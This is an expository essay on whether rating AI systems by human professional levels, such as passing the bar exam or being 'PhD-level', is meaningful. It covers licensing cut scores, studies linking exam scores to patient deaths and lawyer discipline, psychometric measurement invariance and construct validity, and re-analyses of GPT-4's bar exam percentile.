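# Rating AI by human professional levels: when the comparison holds and when it misleads

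## What professional ranks certify, and how well they track skill in people

Rating an artificial intelligence (AI) system by human rank means naming the kind of person whose ability it supposedly matches. Few readers know whether 70% on a set of medical questions is a good result, but almost everyone has some idea of what a doctor can do. The doctor serves as an anchor, a human reference point that gives meaning to an AI system's score. Most anchors are professional tiers, which are ranks people hold by licence, title, rating or years of experience. Examples include resident (a doctor in specialist training), attending physician (a fully trained doctor responsible for hospital patients) and chess grandmaster.

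Developers and journalists freely use such ranks to describe AI. They report that a model has passed the bar exam, the test that nearly every American state requires of law graduates before they may practise, or call its knowledge "PhD-level". Academics do this too. *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI* (Rousse and Scapini, 2026) says that generative AI enables novices to produce "expert-level outputs" without developing skill in the usual way.

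Labels like these can be used to make three different claims, and establishing the first does not establish the other two. A score claim is that a model scored as well on a given test as people of a given tier. A skill claim is that the model has the underlying skill the test measures in those people. A job claim is that the model could do their work. With the bar exam, the score claim is easy to check, since graders can mark the model's answers and compare the total with the pass mark. The skill claim is about legal reasoning in general, including on questions no examiner has written yet. The job claim also covers the rest of a new lawyer's work, such as getting the facts from a nervous client, noticing that a document is missing and answering to a court for a late filing.

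The "PhD-level" label can blur a score claim with a job claim. Universities award a doctorate for original research that takes years to complete, so the label suggests a job claim, that the model can do research. If the evidence for the label is a set of difficult science questions, it supports a score claim. "Expert-level", as Rousse and Scapini use it, describes a product. They discuss practitioners who supervise work they could not do themselves and are still responsible for the result. A document can be as good as an expert's even if the person who delivers it lacks the expert's skill, and one good document is weak evidence that the next will be good.

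People routinely treat a test score as evidence that someone can do a job. A client who hires a licensed lawyer relies in part on an exam the lawyer may have taken decades ago. How far that reliance is justified depends on how people earn the rank and how well they perform afterward.

### How people earn their ranks

A licence is a government's permission to practise. According to *Educational Measurement* (2026), a handbook of testing research, its purpose is to protect the public by ensuring that practitioners have "at least a minimum level of competence". US states and territories run licensing, and they differ on which professions need a licence and what holders must do to keep it. Requirements can also vary within an occupation. Clinical, counselling and school psychologists typically need a licence, while psychologists in other applied fields may not.

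The exam is only one part of licensing. Edwards and Kane, writing in *The Bar Examiner*, a magazine about the licensing of American lawyers, describe several safeguards that work together. A degree from an accredited law school indicates general preparation, the bar exam adds an independent check of minimum competence, and a review of character and fitness covers professional responsibility. Supervised practice and continued learning then affect the quality of the help that clients get. "No single component guarantees effective help," they write. Lawyers and doctors must also follow rules of conduct after admission, and they can lose their licence for breaking them.

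Job titles have no such system behind them. Each employer uses its own criteria to decide who is a junior or senior engineer, and the same title can cover quite different work at two firms. Some AI companies nonetheless use job titles in the thresholds of their safety policies.

A competition rating comes closest to a direct measurement of skill. A chess player's rating depends on wins and losses against other rated players, so it drops when the player declines. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) points out that such standardised measures are rare, and that researchers in most fields identify experts by asking their peers. For example, firefighters might agree that a fire would not have spread so far under a different captain.

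Years of experience are the easiest rank to establish, and evaluators of AI use bands of years to grade hacking tasks. Counting years makes sense if skill grows in a regular way with practice. The brothers Stuart and Hubert Dreyfus developed an influential model of such growth, which Rousse and Scapini set out stage by stage. A novice follows explicit rules, as a new nurse works through a checklist of vital signs and medication times. An advanced beginner starts to notice patterns that can be learned only from exposure, such as the sound of an engine under too much strain. A competent performer chooses a plan that determines which parts of a situation matter, and becomes more emotionally involved in the outcome. A proficient performer sees the situation from the right perspective without deliberating, but still has to think about what to do. In familiar situations, an expert also acts without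 deliberating. An experienced nurse, for example, sees that a patient is getting worse, often before the monitors register it. Some experts go on to mastery, in which they experiment deliberately and sometimes change the field.

The Dreyfus model has serious critics. Some philosophers argue that conscious thought plays a larger part in expert action than the model allows. Psychologists in the tradition of Anders Ericsson attribute elite skill to deliberate practice, which is effortful training on specific aspects of performance with guided feedback. The expertise researcher Fernand Gobet holds that experts combine stored patterns with look-ahead search, and that the model badly underestimates the role of analysis. Rousse and Scapini reply that experts who want to keep learning do return to effortful practice, so Ericsson's account fits within the model. If Ericsson is right, years of experience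 alone are a poor measure of skill, because much time on the job passes without such training. The Dreyfus stages also describe how a person perceives a situation and acts in it, which a list of correct answers does not show.

### What a pass mark establishes

Every licensing exam has a cut score, the lowest passing mark. The Medical Council of Canada set the cut score of its written exam with a modified version of the Nedelsky method, as Tamblyn, Abrahamowicz and colleagues (2007) explain in *Physician Scores on a National Clinical Skills Examination as Predictors of Complaints*. In the method's basic form, judges decide, for each multiple-choice question, which wrong answers a barely competent candidate could rule out. If three options remain, the question adds one third of a point to the cut score, because that is the candidate's chance of guessing right. The cut score therefore depends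 on the judges' idea of a barely competent human candidate.

Everyone who meets a cut score for minimum competence gets the same licence, whether they barely passed or came top. Cut scores also vary by place. *The High Cost of Lowering the Bar* (Anderson and Muller, 2019) reports that California required 1440 points out of 2000 and Delaware 1450, while most states required between 1330 and 1360. A graduate with 1400 points would have passed in most states and failed in California. California chose 1440 because a study found it comparable to 70% on the state's older exam, and the executive director of the State Bar told legislators that there was "no good answer" for why the mark was set there.

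People who pass the bar exam typically score well above the minimum. Candidates who passed the California exam on their first attempt averaged about 1550 points, and first-time candidates from Stanford averaged 1620 in July 2016. A model that scored 1440 would have passed that exam, but with a score well below those of most people who went on to practise after one attempt. Passing the bar therefore doesn't show that a model scored like a typical new lawyer.

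A pass also reflects performance on only one occasion. California often requires disciplined lawyers to retake the exam before they can return to practice. Between 2011 and 2018, only 37 of 360 such attempts succeeded, although all of these lawyers had passed before. Anderson and Muller see this as further evidence that weak exam candidates are disciplined more often. It is equally consistent with exam knowledge fading once people stop studying, and there is no comparison group of lawyers in good standing to tell the two explanations apart.

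### Exam scores and medical care

The most direct test of a licensing exam is whether people who score higher do better work afterwards. In *The relationship between licensing examination performance and the outcomes of care*, Norcini and colleagues (2014) studied 60,958 Pennsylvania hospital stays for heart attack or congestive heart failure between 2003 and 2009. The 2,525 attending physicians had all graduated from medical schools abroad and had taken the Step 2 Clinical Knowledge exam of the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE). After adjusting for severity of illness and for characteristics of the physicians and hospitals, each additional point on the exam was associated with a 0.2% decrease in deaths in hospital. A difference of one standard deviation, about 20 points, was associated with a 4% difference in the risk of death.

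Nobody can assign patients at random to doctors with high and low scores, so the link may reflect other differences between the doctors. *Fitness to practise sanctions in UK doctors are predicted by poor performance*, a study that linked doctors' postgraduate exam results to later sanctions, observes that Norcini and colleagues imply a causal relationship throughout but never discuss causality directly.

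*Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?* (Abulela, Jurich and colleagues, 2025) is a larger analysis by researchers at the National Board of Medical Examiners, which controls access to the exam's data and has an interest in a favourable answer. It covered 150,907 patients with one of five conditions, including pneumonia and stroke, under 1,744 physicians in 170 Pennsylvania hospitals. Patients whose physicians scored one standard deviation higher had 6% lower odds of death (95% confidence interval 1% to 11%). Since 2.7% of the patients in the sample died, an effect of that size would lower the rate to roughly 2.5%, or between one and two fewer deaths per thousand patients.

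Such a difference matters across a health system, but it is nearly useless for choosing between two doctors, because only about 5% of the variation in the likelihood of death was between physicians, compared with 12% between hospitals. Board certification, a further credential in a specialty, had no statistically significant link with mortality once the model included exam scores and the other characteristics of physicians and patients, so the more senior-sounding credential added little information beyond the score.

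Tamblyn and colleagues studied complaints against doctors, an outcome closer to the skill under test. From 1993 Canada required new doctors to pass a clinical skills exam as well as the written one. Candidates worked through 20 cases, many with people trained to play patients, while physicians marked how they took a history, examined the patient and communicated. The researchers followed the 3,424 doctors who sat this exam between 1993 and 1996 and went on to practise in Ontario or Quebec. By 2005 regulators had judged 696 complaints against these doctors to be valid, and 17.1% of the doctors had at least one. A communication score two standard deviations lower was associated with 1.17 more valid complaints per 100 doctors a year, a 38% higher rate, or about 17% for each standard deviation. This relationship is steeper than the one with mortality, probably because a doctor's manner affects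 complaints more than it affects whether a patient with heart failure survives.

In all of these studies, researchers can compare high passers with low passers but can observe little about candidates who fail, because those candidates do not normally treat patients. The evidence is therefore stronger for the claim that higher scorers tend to give better care than for any particular pass mark.

### Bar scores and legal careers

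There is less evidence in law, and it is more contested. Anderson and Muller collected the public records of 240,707 lawyers admitted in California between 1975 and 2016, of whom 97.3% had no public record of discipline. They had no access to individual bar scores, so they used each lawyer's law school to infer a typical score on the law school admission test, and used that to infer a typical bar score. Their estimates were close to the actual school averages for July 2016, with an estimate of 1605 against an actual 1620 for Stanford, and 1570 against 1562 for the University of Southern California.

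They then fitted a logistic regression, a model for yes-or-no outcomes, to 104,992 lawyers. With *s* for the estimated bar score divided by ten and *t* for years since admission, the logarithm of the odds of discipline is

15.98 − 0.138*s* − 0.186*t* + 0.0016*st*.

Under the formula, a lawyer with 1440 points has an 8.8% chance of having faced discipline 35 years after admission. The chance is about 19% at 1330 points and 3.7% at the average score for first-time passers. The model gives every graduate of a school the same estimated score, so it cannot separate the exam from other differences between law schools, such as the kind of practice their graduates enter. Anderson and Muller draw no causal conclusion, but they offer a check that does not depend on law schools. Most lawyers who join the California bar in June have failed the exam at least once, while almost all who join in December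 passed on their first attempt. After 35 years, about 9.1% of June entrants had faced discipline, compared with 4.7% of December entrants.

Comparisons between states point the other way. *Examining the California Cut Score*, an analysis of disciplinary statistics from 48 jurisdictions, found no greater protection of the public where cut scores were higher. Both results can be true. Low scorers within a state may be disciplined more often, while states may differ so much in how readily they punish lawyers that any effect of the cut score is hidden when states are compared.

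Discipline is a crude measure of skill because few lawyers are disciplined, and often for dishonesty or neglect. For a better measure, researchers in Nevada asked supervisors, fellow lawyers and judges to rate the work of 524 recently admitted lawyers. The state bar's magazine, *Nevada Lawyer* (2023), reported that multiple-choice scores had a "negligible, although positive" relationship with the ratings. A total exam score one standard deviation higher was associated with ratings about 2% higher from supervisors and 4% higher from judges, and with no difference in ratings from peers. The study may understate the relationship, since the lawyers nominated their own raters and were unlikely to choose critics. Even so, bar exam scores alone are weak evidence of how well human lawyers do their jobs.

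### What years of practice add

In much of the medical evidence, seniority tracks skill less well than exam scores do. *Systematic Review* (Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai, 2005) covers 59 articles, containing 62 evaluations, that related doctors' age or years in practice to their knowledge or quality of care. In 32 evaluations (52%), performance fell with experience on every outcome measured. In another 13 (21%), it fell on some outcomes and showed no relationship on others. Thirteen found no association, and only one found that performance rose with experience on every outcome.

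All 12 studies of medical knowledge found that more experienced doctors knew less, which has a fairly innocent explanation. Treatments change, and recently qualified doctors learned the current ones. Several of the studies measured quality by adherence to current guidelines, which favours recent graduates for the same reason. Higher mortality is harder to explain this way. The strongest of the seven studies of health outcomes covered 39,007 heart attack patients and found that deaths rose by 0.5% for every year since the treating physician had left medical school.

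Some of the evidence is more encouraging. One study in the review found that, of 454 physicians, those with 6 to 15 years in practice gave the most appropriate care. A later review, *Physicians' clinical experience and its association with healthcare quality*, found no clear link between experience and overall quality, but found that more experienced doctors gave safer care, particularly in surgery.

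Kahneman and Klein suggest an explanation for the difference. They argue that experience produces real intuitive skill when the environment is regular enough to be predictable and the person has enough opportunity to learn its regularities. Chess meets both conditions, and a master learns to recognise an estimated 50,000 to 100,000 patterns over about a decade of serious play. Fire commanders, who have more than a decade of experience with real and simulated fires, usually think of a single plan, run through it in their heads and act on it. Clinical psychologists who forecast individuals' behaviour years ahead work in a much less predictable environment and seldom learn how each case turned out. In nearly all of about 20 studies that the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed in 1954, simple statistical formulas predicted better than the human judges.

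Surgery is plausibly closer to the fire commander's situation, because a surgeon sees bleeding at once, while a family doctor may never hear what became of a patient who went elsewhere. Confidence doesn't help tell these cases apart. Kahneman recalled feeling strongly that he knew each officer candidate he assessed for the Israeli army, but the training school's statistics showed that his assessments had negligible value. So "ten years' experience" is a good anchor in some occupations and a poor one in others.

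### What a short exam leaves untested

A licensing exam tests only a small sample of the work it qualifies people to do. When Tamblyn and colleagues studied the Canadian written medical exam, it consisted of about 450 multiple-choice questions and 36 to 40 clinical problems. Examiners can rely on so small a sample because the candidates already have a lot in common. They have been through medical school, where teachers watched them with patients. They can also see and hear, they remember what happened yesterday, and they have lived among other people all their lives. The exam therefore doesn't need to test whether they would notice that a patient had stopped breathing. Wisconsin relies on shared training even more when it licenses lawyers. Under an arrangement called diploma privilege, law graduates there can enter the profession without a bar exam, based on their coursework and grades.

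Some of what experts know is not on any exam. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in neonatal intensive care units who could tell that an infant was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses could not explain how they knew. By asking about particular cases, interviewers identified a range of cues, some of which were not yet in the nursing or medical literature and a few of which were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

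Examiners have to test an ability separately when they cannot take it for granted. Tamblyn and colleagues found a correlation of 0.23 between doctors' communication scores and their written exam results, after correcting for measurement error, which means the two scores shared only about 5% of their variance. A strong written result was almost no guide to how a doctor would talk to patients, and medical school had not evened out the difference. Nevada's supreme court took a similar view of lawyers in May 2025, when it approved a new licensing exam that includes supervised work with clients to test skills that multiple-choice questions cannot capture, as Weatherford (2025) describes in *Nevada's New Bar Exam Trades Rote Memorization for Real-World Lawyering*.

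Licensed doctors with equal exam scores can still get different results if their training differs. Abulela and colleagues found that patients of physicians who had graduated abroad had 17% lower odds of dying than patients of American graduates, after adjusting for the physicians' exam scores and other factors. Foreign graduates may have faced harsher selection before they reached an American hospital, though the reason can't be determined from the data. Either way, something outside the exam affected how their patients fared. An AI system differs from the ordinary candidate far more than a foreign graduate does, since it has had no childhood, medical school or bedside supervision. If it passes the exam, evaluators have evidence of how well it handles the kinds of question on the exam, but they need separate evidence for every ability that the examiners assumed in people.

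## Measurement theory: what must hold for a score to mean the same in a machine

Examiners treat a candidate's score as a sign of something they cannot observe directly, such as clinical knowledge or legal reasoning. Psychologists call such a hidden skill or trait a construct, and they have worked out what must be true of both the test and the test-takers before a score counts as evidence of one. A score claim doesn't need this theory, but a skill claim does, and so does a job claim based on a skill claim.

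### How a score relates to a skill

The simplest model of a test treats the score on each question as a straight-line function of the construct. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, write it as

*X*ᵢ = *α*ᵢ + *λ*ᵢ·*ξ* + *ε*ᵢ.

Here *X*ᵢ is the score on question *i*, and *ξ* is the test-taker's level of the construct, such as legal reasoning. If *ξ* is zero for an average person, the intercept *α*ᵢ is that person's expected score on the question, so easy questions have high intercepts. The loading *λ*ᵢ is how much the expected score rises with each unit of *ξ*. If strong and weak lawyers do equally well on a question, its loading is near zero and examiners learn almost nothing about legal reasoning from it. The residual *ε*ᵢ covers everything else, such as a lucky guess or a slip. The straight line is a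 simplification, and a curve suits right-or-wrong questions better because the chance of a correct answer cannot exceed 100%.

Nobody can observe *ξ*, so test designers estimate the intercepts and loadings from the answers of a sample of people. They use factor analysis, which finds questions on which scores rise and fall together and attributes what those questions share to a construct. They then drop questions that fit badly and repeat the analysis. The resulting estimates describe how one population responds. In Sühr and colleagues' main example, a personality questionnaire, that population is English-speaking adults aged 18 to 89.

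### Why equal totals do not show equal skill

A test has measurement invariance if it relates to the construct in the same way in two groups. The formal definition comes from Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*. For scores *X* and a group *g*, it requires that

*F*(*X* | *ξ*, *g*) = *F*(*X* | *ξ*),

where *F* is the probability distribution of scores and the vertical bar means "given". The left side is the distribution of scores among members of the group who have a certain level of skill, and the right side is the distribution among everyone with that level. If the two are equal, someone who already knows a test-taker's skill learns nothing more about the likely score from the test-taker's group.

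Psychometricians, who study mental measurement, usually check this in increasingly strict steps. *Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the alignment method*, a study of a depression questionnaire, describes three of them. Configural invariance requires that the same questions measure the same number of constructs in each group. Metric invariance also requires equal loadings, and scalar invariance adds equal intercepts. A given score represents the same level of the construct in both groups only if scalar invariance holds. Meredith argued that fairness in hiring and admissions tests requires an even stricter form, in which the residual variances are also equal.

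Suppose the expected total on an exam is 60 + 10*ξ* for people and 75 + 5*ξ* for AI models, where *ξ* is skill level. A score of 80 then corresponds to a skill level of 2 for a person but 1 for a model. Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, could produce such a gap, because a model may answer a memorised question correctly whatever its skill. The total can also understate models' skill, for example if they lose marks because software cannot read the format of their answers.

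Researchers have documented such failures most fully with personality questionnaires. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave 56 models a 300-item inventory that 20,993 people had also completed. Some items measure the same trait in opposite directions. An anxious person should agree with "I worry about things" and disagree with "I keep my cool", but a respondent who favours high ratings agrees with both.

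The two kinds of item can be used to separate a trait from such a bias. If *θ* is the trait, *b* the bias and *m* the midpoint of the scale, a respondent's average is *θ* + *b* on the items that point towards the trait and 2*m* − *θ* + *b* on the reversed ones. Across respondents, the covariance of the two averages is the variance of *b* minus the variance of *θ*, so their correlation is negative if respondents differ more in the trait than in bias, and positive if they differ more in bias. Across the five traits, the correlations ranged from −0.69 to −0.82 among people and from +0.61 to +0.81 among models. Bias accounted for 81–90% of the variation between models, compared with 9–16% between people. The ten proprietary models, the most capable in the sample, had less bias than the others, but still more than the average person.

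Five of the models answered every item with the same number. Because the inventory has nearly as many reversed items as ordinary ones, the result is a score near the middle of the scale, where most people's averages also lie. A researcher who compared only the averages could conclude that these models had normal human personalities.

Sühr and colleagues examined one item, "is inventive, finds clever ways to do things", which is meant to measure open-mindedness. In a human sample its loading was 0.60, so the trait explained 36% of the variation in answers (0.60 squared). Over 100 runs of GPT-4, a model from 2023, the loading was 0.25 and the trait explained about 6%. This is weaker evidence than the comparison of 56 models because it treats repeated runs of one system as different individuals. The low loading may mean only that the runs differed by chance.

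These results do not carry over directly to professional exams. Exam questions, unlike personality items, have right answers, so a habit of favouring certain options cannot explain a high score. A model that always chose option C on a four-option exam would get about a quarter of the questions right. But the personality studies show that invariance can fail badly while the totals look ordinary. The corresponding check on an exam is for differential item functioning (DIF). A question shows DIF when members of two groups with equal overall ability have different chances of answering it correctly.

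### The case against human tests

Sühr and colleagues compare giving a human test to an AI system with putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but a reading of zero would not mean the robot was dead.

Population mismatch arises because an AI model does not belong to the population on which the designers estimated the loadings and intercepts. The same objection applies to giving young children the SAT, an American university admissions test for older adolescents. Construct mismatch is a more fundamental problem, because the skill or trait itself may not exist in the same form in a machine. Psychologists derived their constructs from the behaviour of people, who have bodies and live among others. A model's behaviour may have different regularities, which would make different constructs useful. Sühr and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop treating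 scores on human tests as measurements of human traits in AI, and should develop tests specifically for AI.

Their argument shows that a skill claim needs support beyond the score. It does not affect the score claim, and it does not show that any particular skill claim is false, since the loadings might turn out to be similar if somebody checked. Wu, Li and Zumbo take the same position on comparisons between countries, writing that the comparability of human groups "should never be naively assumed".

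This check is hard to carry out because it requires a sample from a population of models, and nobody has agreed on what that population is. One public leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, many of them variants of a few originals. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, adds that companies may release only the models that do well in internal tests, and that the set of available models changes quickly. A developer who wants to show that an exam measures legal reasoning in one new model therefore has no obvious population to place it in. Critics have the same difficulty, because a general claim that human tests fail for "AI" also needs a population.

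Even among models, equal total scores can mean different things. MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. Extra training on legal questions could raise a model's overall average considerably, but Sühr and colleagues consider it absurd to say that such training would increase the model's "general intelligence".

### Testing a skill claim with a network of predictions

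If the total score alone cannot show that a test-taker has a skill, other observations might. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, proposed that a construct gets its meaning from a system of laws, which they called a nomological network, that connects it to other constructs and to observable behaviour. Someone who claims that a test measures a construct can derive predictions from the network, and the claim becomes doubtful if those predictions repeatedly fail.

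Their example is a hypothetical test of proneness to anxiety. Scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. That correlation alone could also be explained by something else, such as academic ambition. But scores also correlate 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is, and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale. Patients with anxiety score highest among four diagnosed groups, and scores barely correlate with social class or career goals. Together, these results make ambition a poor explanation.

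Cronbach and Meehl describe a check that is especially relevant to AI. If coaching raises students' test scores and also their performance at school, the test may still be a good measure of intellectual ability, but if it raises only the scores, the test is a poor measure. Training a model on exam-style questions is a form of coaching, so an evaluator can ask whether the model also gets better at legal work that looks nothing like an exam.

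Cronbach and Meehl defined a construct as an attribute "of people", but their reasoning does not rule out machines. They point out that no single procedure measures the temperature of both the sun and a gas at room temperature. Physicists still speak of temperature in both cases, they note, because theory connects the two measurements to the same quantity. By analogy, a model and a lawyer could both have legal reasoning skill if the same predictions held for both.

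Network-based evidence has become a central proposal in recent work on AI evaluation. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) compares it with two rivals. In the psychologist Denny Borsboom's causal account, a test is valid only if the construct really exists and causes the scores. This is hard to show for a language model because researchers have so far traced mostly narrow behaviours, such as addition, to mechanisms inside models. The testing theorists Samuel Messick and Michael Kane hold that validity depends on whether the evidence justifies a particular interpretation or use of a score. Freiesleben thinks their account gives researchers too little help in saying what "reasoning" is.

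Freiesleben's own procedure starts with a theory of how abilities relate. For reasoning, he suggests the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a well-supported model of human cognition in which reasoning is one of several broad abilities that tend to correlate. Researchers would write a benchmark for each narrow reasoning task, such as continuing a number sequence, and combine the results. They would then test many models to see whether reasoning scores rise with working memory scores, as the theory predicts, and are unrelated to emotional intelligence scores. If the predictions fail, either the benchmarks or the theory may be at fault. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first, although he accepts that reasoning may relate to other abilities differently in models than in humans.

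Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models human tests of sexism, racism and morality. Scores on the tests correlated roughly as theory predicts (0.47 between sexism and racism, for example). But the scores did not reliably predict the models' behaviour in realistic tasks, and that prediction is what matters most for a professional rank. Jung and colleagues concluded that such tests need adapting before they are used on models.

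Kearns analysed the scores of 4,395 models on 19 sets of reasoning puzzles. A standard factor analysis produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks shared. Psychologists would be inclined to call such a factor general intelligence in people. Among the models, it correlated with size (the number of adjustable parameters) more closely than any other factor did. When Kearns included size in the analysis, the fit improved and several narrower abilities replaced the dominant factor. Larger models may really be better at most things, so the link with size does not disprove a general ability, but it does make a high correlation between two benchmarks weak evidence that both measure the same specific skill.

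Such checks are not yet possible for most benchmarks. According to *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks found that more than half had no definition of what they measured or relied on a contested one, and that the designers of just under half offered no justification or evidence of validity.

### The case for human tests

All of these objections assume that a score has to stand for a hidden trait. But a test can also legitimately be a sample from a defined universe of tasks, as Cronbach and Meehl recognised. If it samples the work itself, they wrote, the behaviour in it may be "an end in itself". An employer who gives applicants a typing test wants to know how well they type and needs no theory of what underlies that skill.

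Read this way, a score supports a simple statistical inference. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) gives three conditions that are together sufficient for it. The questions must be independent of the model, which rules out training on them. They must also be independent draws from a single distribution, and there must be enough of them. Suppose a model answers 160 of 200 randomly drawn questions correctly. Its estimated score on the whole question bank is then 80%, with a 95% margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points. This inference holds whatever process produces the answers, and it requires neither measurement invariance nor a nomological network.

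This is a strong defence of the score claim, because it extends the claim from the questions a model has answered to all questions of the same kind. It can even support a job claim if the question bank is a fair sample of the job. Multiple-choice bar exam questions are not a fair sample of legal work, because lawyers must work out answers for clients without a list of options. The defence also requires the questions to be independent of the model's training data, which is hard to verify when developers have trained the model on much of the internet.

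Benchmarks can rank models reliably. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt makes this case in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay on the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems website. The best evidence comes from ImageNet, a benchmark on which models classify photographs. When researchers rebuilt its test set by the original method, models did about 11–14% worse, but their ranking stayed the same. Rankings also held on ImageNot, a dataset designed to differ from ImageNet in almost everything except size. Hardt therefore considers model rankings, rather than scores, the main scientific product of benchmarks.

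Sühr and colleagues accept this, but reply that rankings are stable only among models that learned from the same data, which is never true of a model and a person. Ranking a model against people also depends on its actual score. If a model scores 90 and doctors average 85, a ten-point drop on a new version of the test would put the model below the doctors unless their average fell too. Hardt reports that the stability does not extend to benchmarks that combine many tasks into one ranking of language models, where adding weak models can change the order at the top. Reliable rankings thus support the claim that one model is better than another at a kind of task, but they support a claim about a professional tier only indirectly, when someone has already compared one of the models with people on that work.

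The remaining argument is practical. A hospital manager deciding whether a model or a junior doctor should draft discharge letters needs a comparison with junior doctors, which a score on an AI-only scale would not provide. Freiesleben gives a related reason to begin with human constructs: people will understand a word like "reasoning" in its everyday human sense, whatever researchers intend. Most AI-specific tests also have yet to be written, and Sühr and colleagues list the choice of constructs for them among the open problems. These are good reasons to publish human baselines, the scores of stated groups of people on the same test under stated conditions. Such baselines make a score claim more useful but add no evidence for a skill claim. Familiar human labels can also mislead, because readers tend to assume the related human abilities as well.

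### From the exam to untested work

Employers mostly want to know about performance on work that was not on the test. Extrapolating from a test score to that work depends on a correlation, and a correlation describes only the group in which it was measured. Cronbach and Meehl made this point when they wrote that the predictive value of a test consists of a coefficient together with a statement of the sampling conditions.

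For example, suppose that exam scores correlate 0.6 with job skill among human candidates and 0.1 among models (both numbers are invented), and that the two groups have the same average and spread on both measures. If exam scores and job skill are measured in standard deviations from the average, the best prediction of job skill is the exam score multiplied by the correlation. For an exam score 1.5 standard deviations above average, the predicted job skill is 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9 for a candidate and 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.15 for a model. If both measures follow a bell curve, the candidate has about an 87% chance of being better at the job than the average candidate, and the model about 56%.

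Both test-takers earned the same mark, so the score claim is equally true of both. Predicting job skill from that mark depends on each group's average skill as well as the correlation. If the correlation among models were also 0.6, but their average job skill were one standard deviation below that of people, the prediction for the model would be −1 + 0.9 = −0.1, slightly worse than an average candidate. The human correlation of 0.6 is also uncertain, since the Nevada study of new lawyers found a much weaker link between exam scores and ratings of their work.

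A correlation of 0.1 is far below the average correlations between benchmarks in two earlier studies that Kearns cites, which were 0.56 across 29 models and 0.73 across 591. These figures suggest that a model that does well on one test will usually do well on another. The models in these samples differed enormously in size, though, and the correlations are probably lower among leading models of similar size. The figures also don't show how well test scores correlate with professional work, which has to be measured separately.

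Extrapolation often takes several steps, and each can be sound while the whole is not. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, considers legal research in which a system drafts a memo and a lawyer reviews it. Let *B* be the system's benchmark score, *D* the event that the draft has a defect and *Z* the event that a defect remains after review. If review never introduces new defects, then

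*P*(*Z* | *B*) = *P*(*Z* | *D*, *B*) × *P*(*D* | *B*).

The formula needs the share of defects that lawyers miss for systems with a particular benchmark score, not the average across all systems. Suppose one study estimates how often systems with that score produce defective drafts, which is the formula's last term, and another finds that lawyers miss 10% of defects across all systems. Multiplying the two could give the wrong answer, because high-scoring systems may mostly fail by leaving out an important case, which is hard to notice, while weaker systems invent citations that any reviewer would catch. With invented figures, if 10% of a strong system's drafts are defective and lawyers miss half of those defects, then 5% of final memos are defective, five times the 1% that the average would suggest.

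Reynolds also describes a method, which he calls replacement, that avoids the chain. An employment-law group in Ontario could take a sample of its own requests about termination clauses and notice periods, have the system draft the memos and the group's lawyers review them, and count the defects that remain. The result would support a job claim for those two kinds of request, with that version of the system and that review procedure. The group would not need to know whether the underlying model has general legal reasoning skill, but the result would not show how the system handles other areas of law.

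## Licensing and certification exams taken by models

The best-known attempt to rank an AI system against professionals dates from March 2023, when OpenAI announced that its new language model, GPT-4, had passed a simulated bar exam with a score in the top 10% of test-takers. Newer models have since surpassed GPT-4, but its result is still useful because later work compared the same score with several groups of candidates, and its rank changed each time.

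### GPT-4 and the bar exam

Many American states share a single licensing test, the Uniform Bar Exam. Candidates answer 200 multiple-choice questions in six hours, write six essays in three hours, and spend three hours on two practical tasks, such as drafting a memo from a file of legal materials. The multiple-choice and written halves are worth 200 points each, for a total of 400.

Katz, Bommarito and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4 passes the bar exam*, tested GPT-4 on every part of the Uniform Bar Exam. It scored about 297, enough to pass in every jurisdiction that uses the exam, and did better than human candidates in five of the seven multiple-choice subjects. On the written half it averaged 4.2 out of 6. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, reproduced the multiple-choice score of 158 but doubted the written score of 140 because he found problems in the grading.

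OpenAI cited no source for the percentile it reported for GPT-4's bar exam score, and the National Conference of Bar Examiners, which writes the exam, does not publish percentiles. Martínez found a possible basis in a chart from Illinois, where a score of 300 was at the 90th percentile in February 2019. But most people who take the exam in February are trying again after failing in July. In February 2021, Illinois had 426 repeat candidates and 284 first-time ones. The median score, converted to the Uniform Bar Exam scale, was about 264 in a February sitting and 282 in a July one. Among July candidates, GPT-4's score was at about the 68th percentile.

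Even in July, about 23% of candidates nationally are repeating the exam, so Martínez also compared GPT-4 with first-time candidates. He assumed that their scores follow a bell curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*. The share of candidates below a score *s* is then

Φ((*s* − *μ*)/*σ*),

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. First-time candidates average 143.8 on the multiple-choice half. Martínez put GPT-4's 158 at the 79th percentile, which implies a standard deviation of about 18 points.

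Some first-time candidates fail, and a comparison with lawyers has to leave them out. If a share *p* of the group fails and a share *q* scores below GPT-4, then GPT-4's standing among those who passed is

(*q* − *p*)/(1 − *p*).

On the whole exam, GPT-4 scored higher than 62% of candidates (*q* = 0.62). If 27% of candidates failed (*p* = 0.27), GPT-4 would be at about the 48th percentile of those who passed, since (0.62 − 0.27)/(1 − 0.27) is about 0.48. Martínez's estimates for each group are as follows.

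| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written half |
|---|---|---|---|
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

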